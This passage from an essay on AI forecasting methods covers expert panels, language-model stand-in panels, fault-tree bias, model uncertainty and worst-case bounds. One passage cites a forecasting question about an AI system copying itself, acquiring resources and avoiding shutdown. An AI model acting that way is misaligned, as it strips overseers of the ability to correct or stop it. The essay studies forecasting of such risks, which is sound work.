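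The most informative question was about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffective response. It scored 6.3% of the maximum, which is defined as what a forecaster would gain by learning whether AI causes extinction. The best of ten popular questions from forecasting websites scored 0.28%. For events due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. This suggests that people interested in AI risk have been forecasting the wrong events.

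The exact ratio means little because only eight people gave forecasts, and they did so very quickly. The scores also measure how much people *expect* to change their minds, which may differ from how much they actually do when the event happens. And because the answers are conditional probabilities, a disaster caused by AI could raise someone's forecast of extinction by showing that AI is dangerous, even if the public reaction to it made extinction less likely.

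The questions were about extinction, but the same method would work for the arrival of transformative AI. Experts could name the events before 2030 that would most change their forecast for 2035, and forecasters could track those events instead of whichever ones are popular.

### How much disagreement could evidence settle?

In April and May 2023, the same institute asked people who strongly disagreed about AI risk to work out why. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about AI. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions that would bring their views closer together.

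The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, though three of the six who lowered their estimates credited the attention AI risk was getting after the release of GPT-4 rather than the discussions. The participants could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap between the groups.

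One of the best questions for narrowing the gap between opponents' forecasts was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to shrink the median pair's gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Ten equally good questions that each independently closed 5% of the remaining gap would still leave about 60% of it. Questions about AI progress probably overlap, so more would remain.

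The answer to a question can change one person's forecast without narrowing a disagreement between two people. Rosenberg and colleagues describe someone who puts the risk at 25% and thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening. Their forecast would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. The odds are less than a sixth as high with the event as without it, but the forecast moves by only 7.5 points on average because the event probably won't happen. The events that would most change the sceptics' views were mostly different from those that would most change the concerned group's.

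The sceptics and the concerned group gave similar chances, 90% and 88%, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and evidence available by 2030 can do little to test that assumption.

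Pooling such views is risky. The simple average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, but averaging their log-odds gives 1.7%. The result differs sixfold depending on the formula, and neither number represents what either group believes.

### Recent panels on AI risk

The largest recent panel was a three-round Delphi study from September to November 2025. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity over the next five years. They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and organisations made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risk.

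Under business as usual, the average expert gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. For dangerous AI capabilities, the average estimate was 21.5%, falling to about 12% with pragmatic efforts, which implies that these efforts would multiply the odds by about 0.5. For competition between developers, the estimate fell from 16.6% to about 7%, which implies a multiplier of about 0.4.

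These are guessed causal weights for a factor that nobody defined precisely. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short to avoid influencing the answers, and they accept that experts may have imagined quite different policies. A panel can't give a reliable multiplier for "efforts" if half its members picture a reporting rule and the other half picture licences for every large training run.

The definition of a catastrophe is also broad. A loss of $100 billion is far more likely than a million deaths, so some risks may have scored highly because of potential financial losses. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of expert belief and don't claim they are calibrated. They say experts disagreed more about risks without historical base rates, such as AI systems with misaligned goals, and that the Delphi method exposes such disagreements without resolving them.

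The research organisation SaferAI asks experts narrower questions. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that a modeller should map the causal steps from a hazard to the harm before estimating how likely and how severe each step is. Benchmark scores measure what an AI system can do, but they are only inputs to such a model because the damage also depends on who uses the system and what they attack.

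SaferAI has applied this to cyber attacks. Its models multiply the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one makes, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage per success. For one ransomware scenario, nine cybersecurity experts used the IDEA protocol to estimate how these numbers would change if attackers had AI that could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. This one scenario took eight weeks and cost about $10,000.

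Narrow questions are easier to criticise one by one, but multiplying the estimates also multiplies their errors. If experts overestimate each of the four quantities by 30%, the predicted damage is almost three times too high. Experts might do better if they were given a description of the AI system and asked for the total damage, but it would then be harder to see where they went wrong. Touzet and colleagues also stress that the steps depend on one another. For example, an AI system that raises the chance of success will probably attract more attackers.

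### Language models as stand-in experts

Because human panels are slow and expensive, Lorenz and Fritz tried replacing them with language models. They gave five copies of a model different professional roles, such as malware analyst or threat-intelligence specialist. Each copy gave an estimate with reasons, another copy summarised the answers without attributing them, and the five then revised their estimates.

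In one test, the models had to predict how often an AI agent would succeed at a cybersecurity benchmark, given the results of other agents. The two main models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on the three benchmarks. Guessing the average of the other agents gave errors of 12 to 20 points. The models did much worse when Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, which shows that the predictions had relied on knowledge about those agents and benchmarks.

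Lorenz and Fritz also repeated a study by Murray and colleagues on how much language models help people develop malware. The experts were told to assume a 25% chance of success without AI, then estimated the chance with help from an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of one human panel by an average of 5 percentage points, while the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. For the hardest task, the averages of the two human and two AI panels ranged from 38% to 82%. Compared with the 25% baseline, these averages imply that AI help multiplies the odds of success by between 1.8 and 14, depending on the panel.

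The benchmark results don't show that language models can estimate causal weights. The models were predicting one agent's score from a list of similar agents' scores, and their largest errors on one benchmark came when an agent did better than every other agent on the list. Estimating the effect of an unprecedented factor is an extreme case of the same problem. When Lorenz and Fritz had the models repeat a study on melting ice sheets, the models' estimates for 2050 under high warming were about half the human median, and the two models' estimates for 2300 differed by a factor of 2.6.

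A language model's agreement with human experts is also weaker evidence than it looks, because models learn from what experts have written and may share their mistakes. Nobody knows the true answers to the questions in these studies, so a model and a panel of experts could agree closely and both be wrong.

Five copies of one model are also not equivalent to five experts. In another of the cybersecurity studies, copies with different roles differed by only 2.4 points on average in the first round and 0.5 after receiving one another's answers. Switching to a different model changed the answers by more than 4 points in both rounds. In the benchmark tests, the copies' plausible ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and by how much different models' answers differ.

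A cheap panel of model copies is most useful for testing the questions, since few researchers could afford to reconvene human experts to fix one ambiguous sentence. One question about ransom payments listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. It was meant to be about the amount paid by victims who do pay, but most copies multiplied the two figures. Lorenz and Fritz noticed this in the written reasoning, reworded the question and ran it again, and the answers moved much closer to the human experts' answers.

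### The effect of wording

Wording can matter even when every expert understands the question. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for automating every task but 2116 for automating every occupation. Sarma and colleagues report that these medians were 13 and 48 years earlier, respectively, than in the 2022 survey. They also say framing can shift an estimate of the same milestone by 10 to 15 years. So a change of wording can move a forecast as much as a year of unusually surprising progress moved the median for tasks.

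These surveys at least used the same wording each time, so the change in answers from 2022 to 2023 is informative. A panel that estimates an odds multiplier only once offers no such comparison, but a facilitator could ask half of the experts how many years the merged AI project would speed up or delay transformative AI, and the other half how it would change the probability for 2035. If the two halves gave incompatible answers, the panel wouldn't have a single opinion to report.

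Experts can also check their answers for consistency. Suppose an expert gives transformative AI a 30% chance overall and the merger a 20% chance. The expert also puts the chance of transformative AI at 18% if the merger happens and 30% if it doesn't. These answers can't all be right, because the last three imply an overall chance of 27.6%. The facilitator can point this out and let the expert choose which number to change. Consistent answers can still be wrong, but correcting an inconsistency often reveals what the expert had been assuming.

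### Selection and shared error

People who agree to take part in a study of AI risk may be more worried about AI than other experts. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people through a database and referrals, and 20% of them completed the survey. Others nominated themselves. Suppose, for example, that half of a field thinks a factor doubles the odds in the invented forecast and the other half thinks it halves them. The field's average forecast would be 32%. If 30% of the first group and 10% of the second responded, the overall response rate would be 20%, as it was among the people Saeri and colleagues invited, but the panel's average forecast would be 39%.

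Researchers can reweight a panel for observable traits such as nationality or profession, but usually not for worry about AI, because they don't know how worried the people who declined to take part were. Recruiting from both sides, as Rosenberg and colleagues did, reveals the disagreement but not how common each view is. Nearly all of their sceptics were superforecasters and all of their concerned participants were domain experts, so the study can't separate the effect of forecasting skill from that of specialist knowledge.

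A larger panel reduces random errors but not shared ones. Suppose a factor has no effect, so its true multiplier is 1, and each expert's estimate of the multiplier has a 68% chance of being between 1/3 and 3. The table shows the range in which the geometric mean of the panel's estimates would fall 68% of the time. In the last column, the experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5.

| Number of experts (illustration) | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
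|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% to 56% | 13% to 56% |
| 5 | 21% to 41% | 15% to 50% |
| 20 | 25% to 35% | 16% to 49% |
| 272 | 29% to 31% | 16% to 48% |

With that much correlation, even an unlimited number of experts would provide no more information than two independent ones. Nobody knows the true correlation among AI experts. Cooke and colleagues cite research on older panels in other fields, which found that very few experts had strongly correlated errors. But AI experts read many of the same papers, use the same products and follow the same few forecasts. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, one of the most informative questions for each group was whether their own peers would change their minds. Learning from peers in this way may be sensible, but it means a panel contains less independent information than its size suggests.

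This is also a reason to read confidence intervals carefully. Saeri and colleagues give an interval of 16.9% to 26.4% around their 21.5% estimate for dangerous capabilities. The interval describes how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but doesn't include any error that all such experts share.

Despite these problems, asking a panel is usually better than having a modeller guess alone or leave the factor out. The panel's average estimate tends to be more accurate than most of the individual estimates, as in the keyboard experiment. Asking a panel can also reveal that experts disagree about the direction of an effect, which a single modeller might never notice. For the merged AI project, learning that informed people give multipliers from 0.4 to 3 would be more useful than a pooled estimate of 1.06.

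Better evidence about experts' judgement on AI will take time. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, as their questions resolve from 2030, whether forecasters change their minds as they said they would. Researchers could learn sooner by collecting forecasts before every new trial of AI tools. After ten or so trials, they would have enough test questions to see whether some people are consistently better at guessing the effects of AI, and to give those people's forecasts more weight.

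## How much room should a forecast leave for what nobody has thought of?

Experts can estimate the effect of AI developers merging only because somebody thought to ask. Factors that nobody has thought of can also affect when transformative AI arrives, so a forecaster has to leave some room for them. People usually leave too little room for causes they haven't thought of, even when the problem is as ordinary as a car that won't start.

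### Missing branches in a fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram engineers use to show how a system can fail, with a branch for each kind of cause. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a tree of reasons why a car might not start. Six branches named a cause, such as the battery or the fuel system, and a seventh covered "all other problems". People estimated the share of failures that belonged on each branch. Two other groups each saw a tree with three of the named branches missing. A flat battery stops a car whether or not it is on the diagram, so these groups should have added the missing branches' shares to "all other problems".

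| Tree | Share given to "all other problems" | Share if the missing causes had moved there |
|---|---|---|
| Full tree | 8% | |
| Starting system, ignition and vandalism missing | 14% | 47% |
| Battery, fuel system and other engine problems missing | 23% | 61% |

People gave most of the missing share to the branches that remained. Experienced mechanics also gave too little to "all other problems", so knowing about cars didn't prevent the mistake.

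Fischhoff and colleagues explained the result as "out of sight, out of mind", meaning that people judge how likely a cause is by how easily it comes to mind, and the tree determines which causes do. Dubé-Rioux and Russo (1988), in *An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment*, found the same bias in hospitality managers and favoured the same explanation. But Hirt and Castellan (1988), in *Probability and Category Redefinition in the Fault Tree Paradigm*, argued that people were partly reclassifying causes. Someone who sees no ignition branch may reasonably count some ignition faults as battery trouble.

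*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) suggests another mechanism, in which people start by dividing the probability equally among the categories they see, then adjust too little. An equal split gives "all other problems" 14% in a tree with seven branches and 25% in a tree with four. If AI forecasters think this way, one who lists three factors and "anything else" starts with 25% for the unknown, and one who lists ten starts with 9%. The longer list would then leave less room for the unknown, even if the extra factors hardly matter.

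We can't tell from the experiments how much room would have been right. The last column of the table comes from the answers of people who saw the full tree, not from repair records, and those people may have given the named causes too large a share. When Fischhoff and colleagues split one branch into two in another part of the study, its total share rose. The researchers also knew which causes they had removed, whereas nobody can look up the missing branches of an AI forecast. The experiments are therefore a reason to leave more room than feels natural, but we can't use them to calculate how much.

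### When the argument behind a probability may be wrong

In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg considered claims that a scientific experiment has a minute chance of causing a catastrophe. They pointed out that such a probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability has two parts:

P(event) = P(argument sound) × P(event if sound) + P(argument unsound) × P(event if unsound).

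Suppose physicists calculate a risk of 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument contains a serious mistake, and in that case the risk is 1 in 10,000. The possibility of a mistake then contributes a risk of 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the figure they calculated. One of the paper's examples of such a mistake is the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test. The bomb's designers had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing, and the explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as they expected.

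Suppose the forecaster is 80% confident that the model behind the invented forecast of 30% by the end of 2035 is sound. If the right probability would be 10% if the model is unsound, the overall forecast is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10%, or 26%. If it would be 60%, the overall forecast is 36%.

| Trust in the model (illustration) | Forecast if the alternative is 10% | Forecast if the alternative is 60% |
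|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28% | 33% |
| 80% | 26% | 36% |
| 50% | 20% | 45% |

Whether doubt about the model raises or lowers the forecast therefore depends on the alternative forecast, which is also a guess. Davidson's 8% is one candidate, but his method deliberately ignores current AI systems, and the evidence about those systems still counts even if one model is faulty. A forecaster impressed by recent progress might think 60% more sensible. A comment on Richard Ngo's essay *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023) similarly argues that doubting a pessimistic model of AI catastrophe reassures only people who would be optimistic without it.

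The same allowance matters far more for extreme forecasts. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied probabilities to get a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043. If we place 80% trust in their argument and use 10% as the alternative, the probability rises to 2.3%, almost six times as high. The same adjustment lowers the invented 30% forecast by only about an eighth.

Treating a model as either sound or unsound is also a simplification. Correcting the mistakes in the AI 2027 model, for example, moved its forecast later without making the rest of the model worthless. For faults of that size, a forecaster may do better to shift the model's date or widen its range than to switch to an alternative.

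### The model's view and the forecaster's view

Ngo describes a misunderstanding that arises when people report such probabilities. People following what he calls inside view norms state what their model implies, while those following Knightian norms first adjust for "Knightian uncertainty". Ngo uses this term, named after the economist Frank Knight, to mean possible flaws or gaps in a model that people can't account for directly.

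He imagines someone 200 years ago who has to say whether physics will be the fastest-moving science in 2023. This person could consider every existing science and every future one they could imagine, and would still miss computer science. They could reserve some probability for sciences they can't conceive of, but they would have to choose the amount by reasoning about their own ignorance, not from anything they know about science.

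Ngo thinks people can estimate this kind of uncertainty from the type of evidence behind a model, such as how long they have studied the subject and how many successful predictions they have made. That gives the 80% in the example some basis, though a weak one when the model has made few predictions that anyone can check yet.

If speakers don't make clear which norm they follow, listeners can repeat an adjustment the speaker has already made. Suppose a forecaster lowers the model's 30% to 26% and reports only the 26%. A listener who has the same doubts and takes 26% for the model's output will lower it again, to 23%. Ngo also describes a habit, which he calls "pretty unprincipled", of counting all the unexplained probability against whichever claim bears the burden of proof. In the example, this gives 80% of 30%, or 24%, which amounts to assuming that transformative AI can't arrive by 2035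 if the model is wrong.

Ngo advises talking about models where possible, and saying how much a stated probability depends on one's view of Knightian uncertainty. One commenter preferred to name the circumstances in which a model would break, since forecasters can tell when a model built from testable parts no longer matches reality. A forecaster should do this for the parts they can name, but Ngo replied that he meant deeper doubts, such as whether a concept like AI "bootstrapping" will turn out to be meaningful.

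### How the AI Futures Project adjusts its forecasts

The AI Futures Project publishes both the results its members get from running the AI Futures Model with their own inputs and their final, all-things-considered forecasts, which allow for what the model leaves out.

In December 2025, the model with Lifland's inputs gave a median of late 2030 for the automated coder. He moved it to mid-2032, mainly because of "unknown model limitations and mistakes". Kokotajlo and colleagues report that he also suspected a shortage of training data would slow progress more than the model assumed. He set his 10th percentile at mid-2027, about eighteen months away, and his 90th at 2085, compared with the model's 2062. An unexpected obstacle can delay an event by decades, while an unexpected breakthrough can bring it forward by no more than the time remaining.

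Lifland based the adjustment partly on experience. The AI 2027 model's date for the superhuman coder was December 2028, but he had chosen 2030 because he distrusted the model. By December 2025, the later date looked more accurate to him. He wanted a smaller correction this time because he and his colleagues had tested the new model more thoroughly.

Kokotajlo kept the model's median of late 2029 and widened the range in both directions. He gave about a 9% chance of things "going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of there still being no AGI in 2050. He had reason to choose a later date out of caution, and an earlier one because of private information and his intuition.

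Widening a forecast's range raises the probability of arrival by dates before the median and lowers it for dates after the median. In the invented forecast, the end of 2035 comes before the median, so widening the range raises the 30% probability of arrival by then. For a forecaster whose median is 2029, widening the range lowers the probability of arrival by 2035.

Halstead published his first adjustments in August 2026. The AI Futures Project reports that his inputs gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%, partly because he expected unknown factors to cause delay. Someone with 80% trust in the model would get the same figures by assuming that, if the model is wrong, the chances are 20% by 2030 and 40% by 2035, though Halstead didn't calculate them this way.

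He also adjusted the speed of progress after the automated coder. Real research has more steps than the model, and some may have to happen one after another, so he gave each simulation a 25% chance of requiring the next stage to take at least six months. In the other direction, he limited the length of that stage in most simulations because the model leaves out AI help with designing chips. Listing these changes separately is more informative than giving a single adjusted median, since readers can see which omission each change is for and how large he thinks its effect might be.

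### What happened to the adjusted forecasts in 2026

The forecasts moved earlier in April, changed little in August, and moved earlier again in November.

| Update | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025, model | automated coder: late 2029 | automated coder: late 2030 |
| December 2025, adjusted | late 2029 | mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | slightly earlier | little changed |
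| November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher: 2027 | superhuman AI researcher: 2027 |

By April, Lifland's adjusted forecast was earlier than the December model's output. Kokotajlo and colleagues mostly attributed the change to faster growth in the time horizon. This was new evidence about a factor already in the model, so we can't use it to judge whether Lifland had left the right amount of room for unlisted factors.

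In August, Lifland again moved the model's date later to allow for unknown mistakes, though by less than before. Kokotajlo stayed close to the model's forecast. He made his forecast slightly more confident because the model's three methods had agreed. He also moved it one month earlier because AI progress, at about 75% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, pointed to an automated coder in mid-2027.

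The next surprise came within three months, when METR's estimates of progress at Anthropic implied, by the AI Futures Project's calculation, that AI help was making progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the model with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All the forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher, an AI that makes human researchers at an AI company unnecessary, in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Lifland as saying his previous median for that milestone was about 2030.

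A surprise like this should reduce trust in a model. Suppose a forecaster began with 80% trust in a model that gave the speed-up a 4% chance, and 20% trust in an alternative that gave it a 20% chance. After the speed-up happens, trust in the first model falls by Bayes' rule to 0.032/(0.032 + 0.04), or 44%. The forecaster should then give more weight to the alternative or repair the model.

The November revision also makes the experience Lifland relied on weaker evidence. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, coding will almost certainly be fully automated by then, and the AI 2027 model's date of December 2028 will have been closer than Lifland's 2030. His correction looked right in December 2025 but wrong less than a year later. Kokotajlo's wider range held up better because it gave more probability to both early and late dates, but he had become more confident again shortly before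 the surprise.

Neither milestone had arrived, so this still compares old forecasts with new ones by the same people. The November post came out in a hurry, and Lifland and colleagues warned that it might contain modelling errors. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. METR would also not have been surprised by a total speed-up as low as 1.3, which would be much easier to reconcile with the August model.

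It is also unclear whether an unlisted factor caused the surprise. The model already included AI help with research, so the error could have been in a parameter or an equation. Lifland and colleagues tried several explanations and reached no strong conclusion. Even if everything goes as they now expect, one early arrival wouldn't prove that adding time for unknown problems is a bad habit, because doing so can improve most forecasts and still make some worse.

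### Do unlisted factors mostly cause delay?

People who plan a project usually underestimate how long it will take, a tendency psychologists call the planning fallacy. A plan lists the steps that lead to success, and most of what it leaves out is extra work. For *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted an average of 34 days and needed about 55. Even when told to assume that everything would go as badly as possible, they predicted only 49 days.

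Messy real-world work may be an overlooked obstacle of this kind for AI. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) returns to the gap between benchmarks, which favour tasks that a computer can grade, and OpenAI's own research tasks. Naam adds data from Google and argues that the gap is widening. He reports that the 80% time horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the AI 2027 scenario or METR's trend implied.

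Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* also finds that AI systems have shorter time horizons on randomly selected tasks at AI companies than on METR's tests, but it puts the difference at a factor of two or three and doesn't find it growing quickly. In the other direction, its author had underestimated time horizons on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check, expecting them to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tests when they turned out to be about 20 times as long.

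Recent forecasts of AI capabilities have mostly underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected too little, while company leaders had expected slightly too much. Todd's own forecast from March 2025 named four drivers of progress, including reinforcement learning and better software for running AI agents. All four kept working as he had expected, but his figures were still too low, so most of his error presumably came from underestimating factors he had already thought of.

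*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, another post by Mowshowitz, reports that METR's staff also had not expected AI to accelerate research substantially. But most of these surprises, like those in the 2022 tournament, came from a few developments in language models, so the surprises can't establish that unknown factors will keep speeding AI up.

The AI 2027 scenario has erred in both directions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that progress on the measures it tracked was about 65% as fast as the scenario had predicted. By July, Lifland and Kokotajlo thought it was nearer 75%. In November, the acceleration they attributed to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. A forecaster who had concluded in February that unknown factors were causing delay would have drawn the opposite conclusion from the November figure.

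Whether unknown factors are more likely to raise or lower the odds depends partly on how the forecaster made the original estimate. If the forecaster listed the steps needed to build transformative AI, the omissions will mostly be further steps, as in a student's thesis plan, so unknown factors are more likely to lower the odds. A forecast that extrapolates a long trend already reflects past obstacles and breakthroughs, so unknown factors change it only if they help or hinder progress more than they used to.

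The kind of factor that is missing also matters. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a set of predictions Kokotajlo published in 2021. Most of the technical predictions held up, while most of the political and cultural ones did not. Nardo expects politics and the economy to increasingly determine how AI develops, and predictions about them have a worse record. A new law could delay transformative AI, and a rivalry between governments could hasten it.

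Surprises are likely to add up over time, whichever direction they push the forecast. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, Lifland says that a scenario becomes too normal if its writers choose the likeliest event at every step. He gives the example of a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. If the months are independent, the chance of at least one such event in 30 months is 60%, yet a writer who picks the likeliest outcome for each month would include none. Lifland thinks AI 2027 probably had too few extraordinary events.

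As with a single factor of unknown strength, a forecaster who has no view on whether the unlisted factors will raise or lower the odds can't leave the forecast unchanged. Suppose these factors together will either triple the odds in the invented forecast, giving a probability of 56%, or divide them by three, giving 12.5%.

| Chance that unlisted factors hinder (illustration) | Overall forecast |
|---|---|
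| 1/3 | 42% |
| 1/2 | 34% |
| 3/5 | 30% |
| 2/3 | 27% |

If the unlisted factors are equally likely to help or hinder transformative AI, the forecast should rise to 34%. Keeping it at 30% makes sense only for someone who thinks the chance that they will hinder is 60%.

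## Can the shift be bounded without trusting any single guess?

The 34% forecast depends on a guess that unlisted factors will either triple the odds or divide them by three. A forecaster who distrusts that guess can instead calculate the most these factors could move the forecast. This requires only a forecast for the case where none of them occurs and the chance that at least one does.

### Worst-case bounds

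Suppose the invented 30% is the forecast *without* some factor, and the factor has a 10% chance of occurring. By the law of total probability, the overall forecast is

0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × (forecast if the factor occurs).

The first term is 27%. The forecast in the second term is unknown, but it must be between 0% and 100%, so the second term adds between 0 and 10 percentage points. The overall forecast is therefore between 27% and 37%, whatever effect the factor has.

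With ten independent factors of this kind, the chance that none occurs is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The forecaster knows the answer only in that case and has to allow for anything in the other 65%.

| Number of factors, each 10% likely (illustration) | Chance that none occurs | Lowest forecast | Highest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 27% | 37% |
| 3 | 73% | 22% | 49% |
| 5 | 59% | 18% | 59% |
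| 10 | 35% | 10% | 76% |
| 20 | 12% | 4% | 91% |

The table assumes that the factors are independent, which is also a guess. If the ten factors always occurred together, the chance of any occurring would be 10%, and the bounds would return to 27% and 37%. If no two could occur together, exactly one of the ten would have to occur, and the bounds would be 0% and 100%.

A weak assumption about how strong the factors are narrows the range a lot. Suppose no factor can more than triple the odds or cut them to less than a third, and the effects of several factors multiply. With one factor, the range is then 28% to 33%, and with ten it is 16% to 54%. Knowing only the direction of a factor's effect also helps. If one factor can delay transformative AI but not hasten it, the range is 27% to 30%.

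These bounds work because a probability must lie between 0 and 1. Arrival dates have no upper limit, so even a 10% chance of a very long delay could make the average date arbitrarily late. The median date is safer, because a factor with a 10% chance can move it no earlier than the date by which the forecaster would otherwise have given a 44% chance of arrival, and no later than the date for a 56% chance.

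### The same bounds in causal inference

The economist Charles Manski derived bounds of this kind in 1990 for the effects of treatments, and *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) sets out the derivation. Researchers can see how treated people fared, but not how untreated people would have fared with the treatment. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, the average of those unseen outcomes must too, so the width of the bound on the average outcome under treatment equals the share of people who weren't treated. In a forecast, the futures in which the factor occurs correspond to the untreated people.

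To bound an effect, researchers need two such ranges. Suppose half of a group of programmers use an AI tool, and 70% of the users finish a project on time, compared with 50% of the others. If everyone used the tool, the share finishing on time would be at least 35% (half of 70%) and at most 85%. If nobody did, it would be between 25% and 75%. The tool's effect on that share is therefore between −40 and +60 percentage points.

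That range is 100 points wide, half the 200 points possible before anyone collected data. But it includes zero, as it always does for yes-or-no outcomes. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) notes that this is the widest range compatible with the data, since it assumes nothing about why some people chose the treatment. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran had tried worst-case bounds on surveys with missing answers by 1953, and gave them up because they were often so conservative.

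Researchers can also choose a position between assuming nothing and assuming that treatment was as good as random. *Identification of Treatment Effects under Conditional Partial Independence* (2017) lets the chance of treatment depend on the unseen outcomes by a stated amount and calculates the resulting bounds. Readers can then see how much dependence would overturn a conclusion. The cap on the odds multiplier serves a similar purpose for the ten factors.

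However, Manski's method starts from data on how many people received the treatment and how they fared, whereas a forecaster has to guess both the 30% and the 10%. Worst-case bounds remove the need to guess a causal weight, but they still depend on a guess about how likely the factor is. Someone who thinks that chance could be anything up to 20% should widen the range to 24% to 44%.

### How strong would the factor have to be?

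It is often easier to start from a conclusion and ask what would overturn it. Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether a factor could lift the 30% forecast to 50%. Even if the factor made transformative AI certain, the factor itself would need to be at least 29% likely, because 0.29 × 100% + 0.71 × 30% is about 50%. If the factor is 40% likely, it must raise the probability of transformative AI to 80%.

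| Chance that the factor occurs (illustration) | Forecast needed if it occurs | Odds multiplier needed |
|---|---|---|
| below 29% | impossible | none is large enough |
| 30% | 97% | 68 |
| 40% | 80% | 9.3 |
| 60% | 63% | 4.0 |
| 80% | 55% | 2.9 |
| 100% | 50% | 2.3 |

The forecaster now only has to judge whether the factor could be strong enough to produce the shift, not how strong it is. A merger of the leading AI developers, with a 10% chance of happening, can't produce the shift by itself, but recursive self-improvement might, because many forecasters consider it likely and powerful.

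Testing factors separately can understate their combined effect. Three independent factors that are each 15% likely all fall well below the 29% threshold. But the chance that at least one occurs is 39%, so together they could raise the forecast as high as 57%.

The threshold should come from a decision where possible. A commenter on AI critic Gary Marcus's newsletter makes this the first step of a risk assessment, because a probability of catastrophe matters only for particular choices. In the earlier example, a government could spend $40 million to prevent $100 million of harm, which is worthwhile if the chance of transformative AI by the end of 2035 is above 40%. A single factor with a 10% chance can't raise the forecast above 37%, so the government can decide not to prepare without estimating the factor's effect. With ten such factors, the bounds are 10% and 76%, which don't settle the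 decision.

### From smoking to the E-value

Epidemiologists used the same reasoning in a dispute about smoking. By the 1950s they knew that cigarette smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a genetic trait might cause both smoking and cancer. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied that a hidden trait explaining the whole difference would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Nobody knew of such a trait, and few people found one plausible.

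Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding turned this into a general measure, the E-value, in 2017. Suppose a hidden cause is *a* times as common among exposed people and multiplies the risk of the outcome by *b*. It can then produce an apparent risk ratio of at most

ab/(a + b − 1).

If *b* is enormous, this approaches *a*, which gives Cornfield's condition. The E-value is the answer when *a* and *b* are equal. For an observed risk ratio RR, it is

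E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

A ratio of 9 gives an E-value of 17.5, and a ratio of 2 gives 3.4.

In the earlier investment example, the probability of arrival was 43% with heavy investment and 23% without it, a risk ratio of about 1.86 and an E-value of 3.1. The hidden cause was that the technical problems were nearly solved. This was 7.4 times as common when investment was heavy, and it tripled the probability of arrival. By the formula, it could produce a risk ratio of up to 2.4, more than enough to explain the 1.86 even though investment had no effect on arrival.

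Cornfield's argument persuaded people because a factor of nine is large. A small E-value is less persuasive, because hidden causes that triple a probability are easy to imagine in AI, where investors and developers know things outsiders don't. The calculation can't show whether such a cause exists. It also requires an observed risk ratio, but the 43% and 23% would in practice be forecasts.

### Using a range of probabilities

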